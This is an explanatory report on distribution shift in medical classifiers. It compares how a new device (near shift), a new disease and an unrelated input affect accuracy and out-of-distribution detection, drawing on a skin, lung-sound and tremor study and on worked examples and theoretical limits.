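# Near and far distribution shift in clinical models: why a new device can do more harm than an unrelated input

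## What near and far shifts are and how they are measured

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data it receives in use. In medicine it affects classifiers, programs that sort scans, photographs or sound recordings into diagnostic categories. A classifier's training distribution is the range of data it learned from, including the devices, places and patients represented, and few clinics match that range exactly. Researchers call an input from outside the range "out-of-distribution". They build detectors, which score how unlike the training data an input is, so that software can withhold an answer or pass the case to a clinician.

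One example of a clinical model is a neural network that classifies lung sounds. It takes a recording of a patient's breathing from an electronic stethoscope and labels it as healthy, asthma, bronchitis or pneumonia.

In a near shift, the task and classes stay the same, but the data come from a different device, site or setting. For example, a classifier might receive a recording of a patient with pneumonia made with a type of stethoscope that its developers never used. Pneumonia is still one of its classes, but the new microphone changes how the recording sounds. A near shift caused by the recording equipment or its settings is a device shift.

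A new-class input is a relevant input that shows a condition absent from training, such as a new disease recorded with a familiar stethoscope. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (Park, Awadalla and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of COVID-19, which no lung-sound classifier built before the pandemic could have learned to identify.

Finally, someone leaves the recorder running and the classifier receives a clip of people talking. This is a far input, meaning it is unrelated to the task. The network still returns one of its four conditions, because those are its only possible outputs. Park and colleagues tested a lung-sound classifier that labelled speech, footsteps and laughter as crackles or wheezes.

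### Covariate, label and semantic shift

The technical literature describes distribution shifts in terms of the input, X, and its label, Y. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the relation of label to input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Label shift is a change in how common each class is, P(Y). Semantic shift is the appearance of classes that were not in the training data.

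*StethoLM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a language model that answers questions about heart and lung recordings, gives clinical examples of all three shifts. Its covariate shifts include a lung dataset recorded over twelve channels, whereas clinicians conventionally listen at one point at a time, and heart sounds from adults with valve disease, whereas the training recordings came mostly from children. Label shift arises when a disease is more common in one population than in another. The examples of semantic shift are sneezes, sniffles and throat-clearing, which are outside the crackles, wheezes and murmurs that clinical training data emphasise. The terminology is not fully settled, and the survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for a changed relation between input and label.

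In practice, a change of setting usually changes several things at once. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) lists the scanner, disease prevalence and patient population as all differing between CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, two large collections of chest X-rays. A fall in accuracy from one collection to the other therefore cannot be attributed to the scanner alone. Isolating the device's effect requires a paired design, in which researchers record the same patient, tissue or cough on several devices.

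### Disagreement over the word "near"

*Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) traces the phrase "near out-of-distribution" to work by Winkens and colleagues in 2020 and Fort and colleagues in 2021. The paper describes near out-of-distribution data as usually sharing the meaning and style of the training set, which makes them hard to detect. That description could refer to a change in style, such as pneumonia heard through a new stethoscope, or a change in meaning, such as a new disease heard through the old stethoscope.

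Computer-vision researchers mostly took "near" to mean an unfamiliar class. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a widely used collection of tests for detectors, defines near data as showing only a semantic shift and far data as also showing an obvious covariate shift. For a classifier of small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and cats, its near sets are photographs of other objects, and its far sets include handwritten digits and textures. On this view, a familiar object in an unfamiliar style is not out-of-distribution. *COOkeD* (2025) explains that the classifier should be able to classify such an input, so a detector should not reject it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) puts these inputs in their own category, covariate-shifted in-distribution data, and argues that a good model should generalise to them while flagging new classes.

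Under that position, a clinical detector is wrong whenever it flags data from a new stethoscope. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) disagree in *OpenMIBOOD*, which applies the OpenOOD scheme to medical images. They keep the covariate-shifted category but argue that detectors should be able to tell such data from familiar data, because medical training data are often too scarce for a model to cope with every device. The category includes tissue slides from other scanners and brain MRI scans from a scanner withheld from training. They class CT scans of the same people's brains as near, even though the labels (cognitively normal or Alzheimer's disease) are unchanged. Loss of brain tissue shows up less well on CT, and they class a dataset as near when its context differs enough to make unreliable classification likely. The boundary between covariate-shifted and near data therefore depends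 partly on how well the classifier is expected to perform.

Other medical papers define near and far differently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories*, Abdi, Caetano and colleagues (2025) count classes held out from the same dataset as near and every other dataset as far. Park and colleagues use "near-distribution" in almost the opposite sense, for data on the same task from different devices and environments. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) train on skin images from a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier, and treat smartphone photographs of similar skin lesions as the first grade of near data and diabetic foot ulcers as the second. Held-out diagnoses form a separate level, which they consider the hardest. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) divides covariate shift itself into near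 and far by a measured distance between the two sets of inputs.

Much of the confusion comes from using one word for two dimensions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats semantic and covariate shift as independent axes, so an input can be far from the training data on one and unchanged on the other. For example, a car's camera system trained on daytime images undergoes covariate shift at night, when familiar categories appear in unfamiliar light, and semantic shift when a bicycle, a category absent from its training data, appears by day.

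Hong, Yue and colleagues (2024), in their survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, sort shifts into three categories by what has changed. A new disease is a semantic shift. Changes in viewing angle, image quality, acquisition protocol or patient group are covariate shifts. A change of imaging method or body part is a contextual shift, as is any input that is not a medical image. They add this third category because the two-way division into semantic and covariate shifts groups together cases that a doctor would keep apart. For example, a classifier that distinguishes two chest conditions on ordinary X-rays might be given a CT slice and a poor-contrast X-ray, both from patients with one of those conditions. Both would count as covariate shift because neither introduces a new class, but only the poor-contrast X-ray retains enough familiar features for the classifier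 to have a chance of answering correctly. Gutbrod and colleagues considered the three-way scheme but did not adopt it, because it does not account for some of the shifts in their data, such as those between human and canine tumours.

| Source | New device or setting, same classes | Class absent from training | Unrelated input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | not out-of-distribution | near | far |
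| Gutbrod and colleagues | covariate-shifted in-distribution | near | far |
| Abdi and colleagues | no category of its own | near | far |
| Park and colleagues | near | grouped with unrelated inputs | far |
| Anudeep and Sundaresan | near, first grade | separate level | far |
| Hong and colleagues | covariate shift | semantic shift | contextual shift |
| Usage from here on | near shift | new-class input | far input |

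From here on, this report uses the terms as defined in the last row of the table, even where a paper uses them differently. The difference matters most for benchmark results, because a published score for "near" detection usually measures performance on new-class inputs, and the test data may include no change of device. Some cases, such as the CT slice given to an X-ray classifier, fall between the columns and are best described directly.

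### Measuring the classifier

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Many medical classifiers output a score, and developers choose an operating threshold above which the score counts as positive. ROC-AUC does not depend on this threshold. It is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen diseased case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

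In an invented example, eight people have their chests recorded on the familiar stethoscope. The classifier gives the four with pneumonia scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four healthy people scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With an operating threshold of 0.6, it catches three of the four pneumonias and clears all the healthy people, an accuracy of 7/8, or 87.5%. The sick person has the higher score in 15 of the 16 possible pairs of one sick and one healthy person, so the ROC-AUC is 15/16, or about 0.94.

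A clinic then changes its stethoscope, and the new one halves every score. The highest score is now 0.45, which is below the threshold, so all four patients with pneumonia are sent home as healthy and accuracy drops to 50%. The ROC-AUC is still 0.94, because halving the scores doesn't change their order. A study that reports only ROC-AUC can therefore miss a device shift that would be disastrous at a fixed threshold. In this case, a new threshold would fix the problem without a new model. If the new stethoscope had scrambled the order of the scores, no threshold would have recovered the lost accuracy.

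Accuracy can't be measured on a far input that has no right answer. A clip of conversation, for example, is not asthma, bronchitis, pneumonia or a healthy chest. The title of Wollek, Willem and colleagues' (2022) paper on chest X-ray classifiers, *A knee cannot have lung disease*, makes the same point. A new-class input does have a right answer, but it isn't one of the classifier's labels, so any label the classifier gives is wrong. Sometimes researchers can work around the problem. If a classifier only decides whether a disease is present, they can count any positive result on a recording of a healthy person as an error, even if the recording shows that person out walking. In general, though, they can't calculate the extra harm from a near shift by subtracting accuracy on far inputs from accuracy under the near shift. They have to compare how often each leads to a wrong diagnosis that nobody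 stops, which also depends on the detector.

### Measuring the detector

Detection AUROC is ROC-AUC applied to a detector of shifted inputs. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen shifted input as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the detector tends to score familiar inputs as more unusual than shifted ones.

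In use, a detector also needs a cut-off, which is commonly set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. The flag rate at 5% false alarms is the share of shifted inputs that the detector flags at that setting. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still miss most shifted inputs. For example, 100 recordings from an old stethoscope and 100 from a new one make 10,000 possible pairs. If the new recording has the higher strangeness score in 8,000 of them, the detection AUROC is 0.80. The same detector might wrongly flag 5 of the old recordings and flag only 30 of the new ones, so the other 70 new recordings would go on to a diagnosis without a warning.

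Park and colleagues call this quantity the true negative rate at a 95% true positive rate. Anudeep and Sundaresan report its complement, FPR95, which is the share of shifted inputs the detector fails to flag and would be 70% in the example. *CLASP* (2026), which tests detectors on tissue slides, chest X-rays and brain scans, also reports FPR95 but treats out-of-distribution inputs as the positive class. Read literally, its FPR95 is a different quantity, the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the shifted ones.

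### What a detector computes

The inner layers of a neural network turn an input into features, which are lists of numbers that respond to patterns in the image or sound. The last layer turns the features into one raw score, or logit, per class. Detectors that researchers can add to a trained classifier without retraining it use either the features or the logits.

The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, giving positive values that add up to 1, like probabilities. The largest value is the softmax confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its own answer. The detector treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unusual. A weakness of this score is that the division keeps only the differences between logits. Logits of 5, 1, 0 and 0 give a confidence of about 97%, and so do logits of 2, −2, −3 and −3, although the evidence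 for every class is weaker in the second case.

Energy keeps what the division throws away. With logits f₁ to f₄ it is

E = −log(exp f₁ + exp f₂ + exp f₃ + exp f₄),

usually with an adjustable "temperature" that rescales the logits. For the two sets of logits above, the energy is about −5.0 and −2.0. Familiar inputs should produce large logits and hence a low energy, so the detector flags the higher value. The method still depends on the logits alone. If a conversation happens to excite the "asthma" output strongly, energy and softmax confidence will both mark it as familiar.

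The Mahalanobis detector works from the features. For each class it computes the average feature vector of the training examples, μ, and their covariance, Σ, which records how widely each feature varies and which features vary together. The distance of a new input x from the class average is then

D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Σ scales distance by the spread of the training data, so a deviation of 2 counts as half a unit on a feature with a standard deviation of 4, but as four units on a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5. The detector flags an input if its distance to the nearest class is large. Some implementations use one layer and others use several. Gutbrod and colleagues point out that early layers respond to basic properties such as edges and colours, where a change of scanner is more likely to show. The method assumes that the examples of each class form a single, roughly bell-shaped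 cloud.

Gram matrices record which features occur together. Each layer of the network has many channels, and each channel maps where in the input one pattern appears. Multiplying two of these maps point by point and adding up the products gives a large number if both patterns tend to be strong in the same places. The Gram matrix is the table of these numbers for all pairs of channels, and it describes texture and style more than content. As Park and colleagues explain the method, the detector stores the smallest and largest value of every entry for each class in the training data, and does the same for Gram matrices computed from channel values raised to higher powers. For a new input, it measures how far each entry falls outside the range stored for the predicted class, scales these deviations to make them comparable across layers, and sums them. An input whose entries all stay within the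 range scores zero, even if the classifier's diagnosis is wrong.

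## One study of skin images, lung sounds and tremor recordings

Park and colleagues, at the University of Washington, tested the same classifiers and detectors on both near shifts and far inputs, so the two can be compared directly. They used three publicly available health models, one for photographs, one for sound and one for motion data. All three were less accurate on data from elsewhere, the near shift, than on familiar data. The Mahalanobis detector flagged the near data much less often than unrelated inputs for two of the models, but more often for the third. In all three cases, the near shift involved more than a change of equipment.

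### Models, datasets and detectors

The skin model sorts dermatoscope photographs into seven kinds of lesion. It was trained on HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 images. *Decoding skin cancer classification* reports that the collection took two decades to assemble and came mainly from a skin cancer practice in Queensland and the Medical University of Vienna. For the near shift, Park and colleagues used ISIC 2017, a set of dermatoscope images that the International Skin Imaging Collaboration released for a competition. Their far inputs included CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of vehicles and animals.

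The lung-sound model labels the sounds in a recording and does not name a disease. Its four classes are normal breathing, crackles (short popping sounds), wheezes, and crackles and wheezes together. It was trained on ICBHI 2017, a set of 920 recordings from 126 people. The near set came from another electronic stethoscope, and the far inputs came from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds from online videos.

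The tremor model uses motion-sensor recordings to predict whether a person has Parkinson's disease. Its near set contained tremor recordings from Kaggle, a website where people share datasets. The far inputs were recordings of people doing ordinary physical activities, including the MHEALTH dataset.

Park and colleagues then tried three detectors on each model: Mahalanobis distance and Gram matrices, which use the network's inner features, and energy, which uses only its final scores.

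### Accuracy and detection

Accuracy fell from 92.05% to 74.00% for the skin model, from 82.01% to 26.67% for the tremor model and from 78.50% to 2.10% for the lung-sound model. The paper summarises these losses as "18% to 76%", meaning percentage points. The exact differences are 18.05, 55.34 and 76.40. The skin model lost about 20% of its original accuracy, the tremor model 67% and the lung-sound model 97%.

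When set to wrongly flag 5% of familiar skin images, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 99.83% of the CIFAR-10 photographs but only 10.13% of the ISIC 2017 images. For lung sounds, it flagged 97.96% of the AudioSet clips and 45.60% of the recordings from the other stethoscope.

Combining these figures gives a rough measure of silent failure. Out of 100 ISIC images, the skin model gets 26 wrong and the detector flags about 10, so between about 16 and 26 wrong answers go unflagged, depending on how many of the flagged images are errors. Every answer on CIFAR-10 is wrong, but the detector fails to flag fewer than one image in 100. The last column of the table applies the same arithmetic to the other datasets, assuming that accuracy and flag rate refer to the same inputs.

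| Data | Relation to training data | Accuracy | Flagged by Mahalanobis detector | Wrong and unflagged, per 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (skin) | familiar | 92.05% | 5% | 3 to 8 |
| ISIC 2017 | near | 74.00% | 10.13% | 16 to 26 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | no right answer | 99.83% | under 1 |
| ICBHI 2017 (lung) | familiar | 78.50% | 5% | 17 to 22 |
| Other stethoscope | near | 2.10% | 45.60% | 52 to 54 |
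| AudioSet | far | no right answer | 97.96% | about 2 |
| Tremor training data | familiar | 82.01% | 5% | 13 to 18 |
| Kaggle tremor set | near | 26.67% | 98% | 2 at most |

For skin images and lung sounds, the near shift does far more harm than the unrelated input, even though an unrelated input never gets a correct diagnosis. A clinic is also likely to encounter near shifts much more often, because a new stethoscope produces shifted recordings all day, while someone might upload a photograph of a cat only occasionally.

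AudioSet is an imperfect far set because some of its clips contain breathing, coughs or wheezes, which are closer to the task than sounds such as footsteps. The detector still flagged nearly all of AudioSet, so it may have been responding to how the clips were recorded as much as to what was in them.

### Results that go against the claim

The tremor data do not fit the pattern. The Kaggle set counts as near, yet the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of it. If software withheld every flagged result, the tremor model would give fewer wrong answers on the Kaggle set than on familiar data, despite being much less accurate on the Kaggle set. However, almost no one in the Kaggle set would receive a result.

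Whether a near shift is harder to detect than a far one also depends on the detector. The energy detector flagged ISIC 2017 and the Kaggle set more often than it flagged the far inputs for the same models, the opposite of the Mahalanobis detector's results for skin images. In their abstract, Park and colleagues credit the Mahalanobis and Gram methods, but not energy, with detecting out-of-distribution data accurately. The Mahalanobis method fits that description much better on CIFAR-10 than on ISIC 2017.

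The tremor model was less accurate on one far dataset than on the near one. Park and colleagues tested it on activity recordings, where the correct answer is always "no" because the people are healthy. Its accuracy was 10.00% on MHEALTH and 45.83% on another activity dataset, compared with 26.67% on the near set from Kaggle.

The MHEALTH result, however, comes from very few people. The two percentages match 1 correct out of 10 participants in one dataset and 11 out of 24 in the other. For 1 out of 10, a 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 45%, which easily includes the Kaggle figure. Combining the two activity datasets gives 12 correct out of 34, or 35%. The tremor model clearly does badly on both kinds of shift, but the datasets are too small to show which is worse.

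### What changed besides the device in the skin data

The skin comparison would be misleading if some of the test images were also in the classifier's training data, which is a real risk with skin datasets. Cassidy, Kendrick and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the ISIC image datasets*, removed 14,310 duplicate files from the training sets of the 2016 to 2020 competitions. HAM10000 was the entire 2018 training set and appeared again in later years.

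HAM10000 and ISIC 2017 do not seem to overlap, though. Maron, Hekler and colleagues (2021) used both collections in *Reducing the Impact of Confounding Factors on Skin Cancer Classification* and describe them as mutually exclusive. Cassidy and colleagues also list HAM10000 as a separate component of the competition data. Any images in both sets would probably have made ISIC 2017 easier for the classifier, so the true drop would be larger than 18 points.

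A more serious complication is that Park and colleagues scored the model on seven classes for HAM10000 but on two for ISIC 2017. Merging classes normally makes a task easier. If the model mistakes a mole for another harmless growth, its answer is wrong with seven classes but right when both count as benign. If each of the seven classes fits entirely within one of the two, the model's two-class accuracy on HAM10000 would have been at least 92.05%. The drop in accuracy would then have been at least 18 points with two classes on both datasets.

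How good 74% is also depends on the mix of cases. Cassidy and colleagues report that 374 of the 2,000 ISIC 2017 training images show melanoma, so a program that always answered "benign" would be right on 81.3% of them. If the images in the experiment had a similar mix, the skin model did worse than that program. On HAM10000, where 6,705 of the 10,015 images are ordinary moles, always giving the most common answer would score 67%, about 25 points below the model's score.

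Maron and colleagues avoided both problems by using the same two labels, melanoma and mole, on every dataset and by reporting balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers in each class, so a classifier that always gives the more common answer scores only 50%. Averaged over five training runs, classifiers trained on HAM10000 had a balanced accuracy of 89.4% on held-out HAM10000 images and 58.9% on ISIC 2017 images. ROC-AUC fell from 0.964 to 0.636. The change of labels therefore cannot be the only cause of the loss in Park and colleagues' experiment. A new operating threshold would not have recovered most of the loss in Maron and colleagues' version, because the classifiers had largely lost the ability to rank melanomas above moles.

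Scores fell much less in the reverse direction. Classifiers trained on ISIC 2017 scored 80.0% on held-out images from that collection and 76.5% on HAM10000. Maron and colleagues note that ISIC 2017 contains many more artifacts, such as ink marks, rulers and hairs, and more lesions confirmed by biopsy, which probably means more borderline cases. The artifacts, the harder cases or a difference in cameras may explain the larger drop for classifiers trained on HAM10000.

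Two further experiments in the same paper help to separate these explanations. One used PH2, a set of images from a Portuguese hospital, most of which have black corners. The classifiers trained on HAM10000 correctly identified only 30.9% of the moles in PH2 as benign. When Maron and colleagues cropped out the corners, the figure rose to 65.8%, while the share of melanomas detected hardly changed. They suspect that the classifiers had learned to associate black corners with melanoma, but caution that cropping also changes an image's resolution and may remove part of the lesion. Even before cropping, ROC-AUC on PH2 was 0.894, which means the classifiers still ranked most melanomas above most moles. Much of the error therefore came from where the threshold was set.

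In the other experiment, Maron and colleagues used a separate network to outline each lesion and remove the skin around it, in both training and testing. For classifiers trained on HAM10000, this raised balanced accuracy on PH2 from 63.2% to 84.4%. It made little difference on ISIC 2017, where balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.0% and ROC-AUC fell from 0.636 to 0.628. Clutter around the lesion seems to explain much of the failure on PH2 but little of the failure on ISIC 2017. The remaining failure could come from harder cases, artifacts lying across the lesion, or differences in how cameras capture the lesion itself.

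### Why 2.10% is too low to be only a device effect

The lung-sound result has the largest drop and is the hardest to interpret. Random guessing among four classes gives an accuracy of about 25%, however common each class is. If a new microphone destroyed all the useful information, the classifier's accuracy would move towards that level, or towards the frequency of whichever class it kept choosing. The classifier must make systematic errors to score 2.10%.

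The stethoscope set appears to be a public collection of recordings from 112 people. *High-accuracy lung sound classification for healthy versus unhealthy diagnosis* describes 35 of them, or 31%, as healthy. If those people's recordings are labelled "normal", a program that always answered "normal" would have scored at least 31%. A classifier with 2.10% accuracy must have mislabelled more than nine in ten of the healthy people's recordings, as well as almost every recording with a crackle or wheeze.

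Mismatched labels could produce a very low score. A program stores classes as numbers, and if 0 means "normal" in one dataset and "crackles" in the other, a correct answer counts as an error. A new device could also produce a very low score if its sound made the classifier give the same rare answer each time. For example, if 2% of recordings had both crackles and wheezes and the classifier chose "both" for everything, its accuracy would be 2%. Counting how often the model gave each answer would help distinguish these cases.

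Differences in how the recordings were prepared are another possible explanation. According to *Deep learning-based lung sound analysis for intelligent stethoscope*, medical teams labelled ICBHI 2017 one breath at a time, marking 6,898 breathing cycles that averaged 2.7 seconds. Recordings in the 112-person collection last 5 to 30 seconds, so a classifier trained on single breaths might have received several at once. If software instead cut the long recordings into pieces, each piece might have inherited a label that did not fit, such as "wheeze" for a breath without one.

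The stethoscope may not even have been new to the model. *High-accuracy lung sound classification for healthy versus unhealthy diagnosis* identifies the device behind the 112-person collection as a 3M Littmann 3200. A systematic review, *Machine Learning for Automated Classification of Abnormal Lung Sounds*, lists the same stethoscope among the four devices used to record ICBHI 2017. The 112-person collection uses three filter settings that emphasise different frequency ranges, which could have caused a device shift without a change of stethoscope. But the patients, labelling and recording length also changed, so the 76-point drop is best read as the combined effect of moving to another group's dataset, possibly along with a processing error.

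### Simulated tremor

The tremor near set has a different weakness because healthy people produced its recordings by imitating a tremor. If the dataset labels an imitation as Parkinson's, a model that correctly answers "no Parkinson's" is marked wrong. The accuracy of 26.67% is well below the 50% expected from a coin toss, which again suggests a more systematic cause than a noisier sensor.

The imitation may also explain why the set was so easy to detect. A deliberate shake could differ from a real tremor in its speed, strength or regularity, and the detector may have picked up that difference instead of the change of device. This weakens the Kaggle set both as evidence that device shifts ruin accuracy and as a counterexample to the claim that they are hard to detect.

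Park and colleagues show with all three models that a classifier can do well on its own dataset and badly on another group's data for nominally the same task. Their skin and lung results also show that a detector can reject almost every unrelated input and still accept much of the other group's data. The study can't show how much of either problem comes from the device, because each model had only one near set, and the people in it changed along with the equipment.

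### Showing the detector's score to users

Park and colleagues also studied how people use a detector's output. They converted it into a "confidence score", displayed it alongside the model's result, and tested it with 192 users. When making medical decisions, participants tended to rely on results with high scores and disregard those with low scores. The paper reports 155 men and 67 women, which adds up to 222 participants rather than 192, so at least one of these figures is wrong.

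The study measures how people react to the confidence score. The score is useful only if it is low when the model is likely to be wrong. A score based on the Mahalanobis detector would be low for a photograph of a cat. But the detector treated about 90 in every 100 ISIC 2017 images as familiar, including at least 16 that the skin model got wrong. The score could therefore be high for those wrong answers, and users who sensibly trust high scores would then accept a wrong diagnosis.

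## Theory: how a small shift can cost accuracy and escape notice

Park and colleagues' skin classifier lost 18 points of accuracy on images that its Mahalanobis detector mostly accepted as familiar. This can happen when the classifier's answer depends on only a few features, because a small change in one of them can make the answer wrong. The detector adds up deviations over all the features, so the same change may barely affect the total.

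### A worked example

Suppose a network turns each chest image into 100 features that are independent and have a variance of 1 within each class. Half the patients are healthy and half have a disease. Feature 1 averages −2 in healthy patients and +2 in patients with the disease. The other 99 features average 0 in both classes because they respond to things like background brightness, which are unrelated to the disease in this example.

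The classifier labels an image diseased if feature 1 is above 0. It misclassifies a healthy person only when feature 1 is more than two standard deviations above the healthy average, which happens 2.3% of the time. By symmetry, it also misses 2.3% of diseased people, so its average error is 2.3%.

A new device then adds 1.5 to feature 1 in every image. The healthy average moves to −0.5, only half a standard deviation below the threshold, and the classifier now classifies 30.9% of healthy people as diseased. The diseased average moves to 3.5, so the classifier misses almost nobody with the disease (0.02%). The average error is about 15%. If the device had subtracted 1.5 instead, the classifier would have missed 30.9% of diseased people and classified almost no healthy people as diseased.

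The ROC-AUC is unchanged at 0.998, as it was with the stethoscope that halved every score. Moving the threshold from 0 to 1.5 brings the error back to 2.3%, but someone first has to find out that the readings have changed and by how much.

The Mahalanobis detector barely detects this shift. With independent features of variance 1, the squared distance to a class average is the sum of 100 squared deviations. On the familiar device, this sum averages about 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. The new device raises the average by only about 1.5. A displacement of 1.5 would normally add 1.5², or 2.25, but the increase is smaller because the detector measures the distance to the nearest class, and some healthy images have moved closer to the diseased average. The detection AUROC is about 0.53. At a threshold that flags 5% of images from the familiar device, the detector flags about 6% of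 images from the new one.

An input can be ordinary on feature 1 but lie 30 units from the average on feature 50, which the classifier does not use. Its squared distance is about 1,000, and the detector separates such inputs from familiar ones almost perfectly. The detector is right to reject such an input if it is a photograph of a car. But it would just as reliably reject a chest image with a bright sticker beside the patient, which the classifier would still diagnose correctly 97.7% of the time.

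### Features that drown out the shift

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, found the same dilution in a trained network. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, and tested the detector on CIFAR-10, whose photographs show other kinds. Because the unfamiliar images belonged to new classes, the experiment provides no direct evidence about devices.

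Ren and colleagues then split the Mahalanobis distance into contributions from separate directions in the feature space. In the 120 directions where the training data varied most, the unfamiliar photographs were clearly farther from the class averages than familiar ones. The two sets looked alike in the remaining directions, but these were so numerous that they made up much of the total distance. The detection AUROC was about 0.75. They also simulated data in which only one feature distinguished the unfamiliar inputs, and the detector's AUROC on that data was 0.83.

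The proposed remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the squared distance to the nearest class minus the squared distance to the average of the whole training set, regardless of class. A feature that carries no information about class adds about the same amount to both distances, so its contribution cancels out. This change raised the AUROC to about 0.81 on the photographs and to 1 in the simulation.

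In the worked example, the 99 uninformative features cancel in the relative distance, and the AUROC for the new device rises from 0.53 to about 0.70. But feature 50 is one of them, so the displacement of 30 in that feature has no effect on the relative distance, and the AUROC for the displaced input is 0.5.

| Input | Classifier's average error | Mahalanobis AUROC | Relative Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
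| Familiar device | 2.3% | not applicable | not applicable |
| New device, feature 1 raised by 1.5 | 15.4% | 0.53 | about 0.70 |
| Feature 50 displaced by 30 | 2.3%, if it has a right answer | almost 1 | 0.5 |

The Mahalanobis method assumes that feature vectors form bell-shaped clouds. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) link the method's uneven performance across networks to severe violations of this assumption. The lengths of the vectors vary too much for it to hold. Rescaling every vector to the same length consistently improved the method across the 44 models they tested. A Mahalanobis detector's poor score may therefore be due to the network as well as the shift.

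### The same reading, a different diagnosis

The new device in the example produces unusual readings and also changes what a reading means. On the old device, a value of 0.5 on feature 1 means an 88% chance of disease. On the new device, the same value comes from a patient who would have scored −1 before, and the chance of disease is about 2%. The classifier still treats 0.5 as a reading from the old device, and the error can't be detected from that value alone.

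*Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) calls a change of scanner, resolution or contrast an acquisition shift and describes it as a change in P(X|Z), the distribution of images given the underlying state of the body. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes it as a change in the function x = f(z) that turns that hidden state z into an image x. The label depends on z. If f changes and the classifier does not, the classifier infers the wrong state from the image.

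"Covariate shift", which implies an unchanged P(Y|X), can therefore be a misleading name for a change of device. The name fits if the device alters only features unrelated to the disease, or if its images look so different that no image could have come from both devices. It is wrong if the same image could have come from either device but indicates a different probability of disease on each. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 82 studies, gives differences between scanners as an example of both covariate shift and conditional shift, where the appearance of a disease, P(X|Y), changes.

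### Shortcuts

In the worked example, the classifier uses a real sign of disease, and the device distorts it. A classifier can also learn a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how the training data were collected. Abdelsamea and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia classifier that relies on marks the imaging device leaves in the image.

Suppose a hospital has two X-ray machines, and the one on the ward prints a small marker in the corner of each image. Staff use the ward machine for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, so it produced 900 of the 1,000 pneumonia images in the training set but only 100 of the 1,000 healthy ones.

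Training adjusts the network to make fewer mistakes on these images, using whatever features achieve that. The marker alone gives the right answer 90% of the time. It is also easy to learn, because it looks the same in every image, whereas pneumonia looks different from patient to patient. If the developers test the network on other images from the same hospital, the marker still predicts pneumonia, so the test result looks good.

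A second clinic adopts the classifier but has only the ward type of machine, so every image carries the marker. A classifier that relied on the marker alone would diagnose everyone with pneumonia, and if 10% of the patients had it, accuracy would be 10%. At a third clinic, whose machine prints no marker, the same classifier would classify everyone as healthy. With the same mix of patients, its accuracy would be 90%, although it would miss every case of pneumonia. Most classifiers combine shortcuts with real signs of disease, so they lose less accuracy. Maron and colleagues suspected that their skin classifiers associated black corners with melanoma, and those corners could work in the same way as the marker.

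A detector may not flag the images from the second clinic, because half of the training images also had the marker. A marker together with healthy lungs would be unusual, since it occurred in only 5% of the training set. But feature-based detectors use the classifier's own features. If the network relied on the marker and never learned to represent the lungs well, its features may not distinguish the unusual combination from the common one.

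### Limits on harm and detection

Two limits hold for any classifier and any detector. Both use total variation, t, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, if 50% of the old images and 70% of the new ones have a marker, t is at least 0.2. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input.

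*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026), a paper on software that tries to identify AI-written essays, gives the definition and an inequality that follows from it. The average of any score between 0 and 1 can differ by at most t between the two distributions. A classifier's error rate is the average of a score that is 1 when the classifier is wrong and 0 when it is right, so if the joint distributions of images and labels differ by t, the error rate can rise by at most t.

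For the detector, the relevant score is 1 when it flags an input. Its flag rate on shifted inputs can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most t, where t now compares the inputs alone. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, show how this limits the AUROC of any detector that judges one input at a time. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the flag rate against the false-alarm rate. At best the curve starts at t, rises in step with the false-alarm rate until it reaches 1, and stays there. The area under that line is

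AUROC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2.

At t = 0.2 the formula gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02, or 0.68. With 5% false alarms, no detector can flag more than 25% of the shifted inputs. In a pure covariate shift, the input distributions differ by the same t as the joint distributions, so a model's error rate could rise from 5% to as much as 25% while every such detector missed at least three quarters of the shifted inputs. For a far input that could never have come from the training distribution, t is 1 and the formula allows perfect detection.

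The limits describe the worst case, and the actual harm is often smaller. In the worked example, the joint distributions differ by 0.55, but the error rises by only 0.13. The input distributions differ by t = 0.44, which caps any detector's AUROC at 0.85. The best possible detector compares how probable an image is on each device, and the geometry of the ROC curve guarantees it an AUROC of at least 1/2 + t/2, or 0.72. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC of 0.53 is therefore low mostly because of its design. But to build the better detector, developers would need to know how the new device changes the images, and with that knowledge they could correct the threshold instead.

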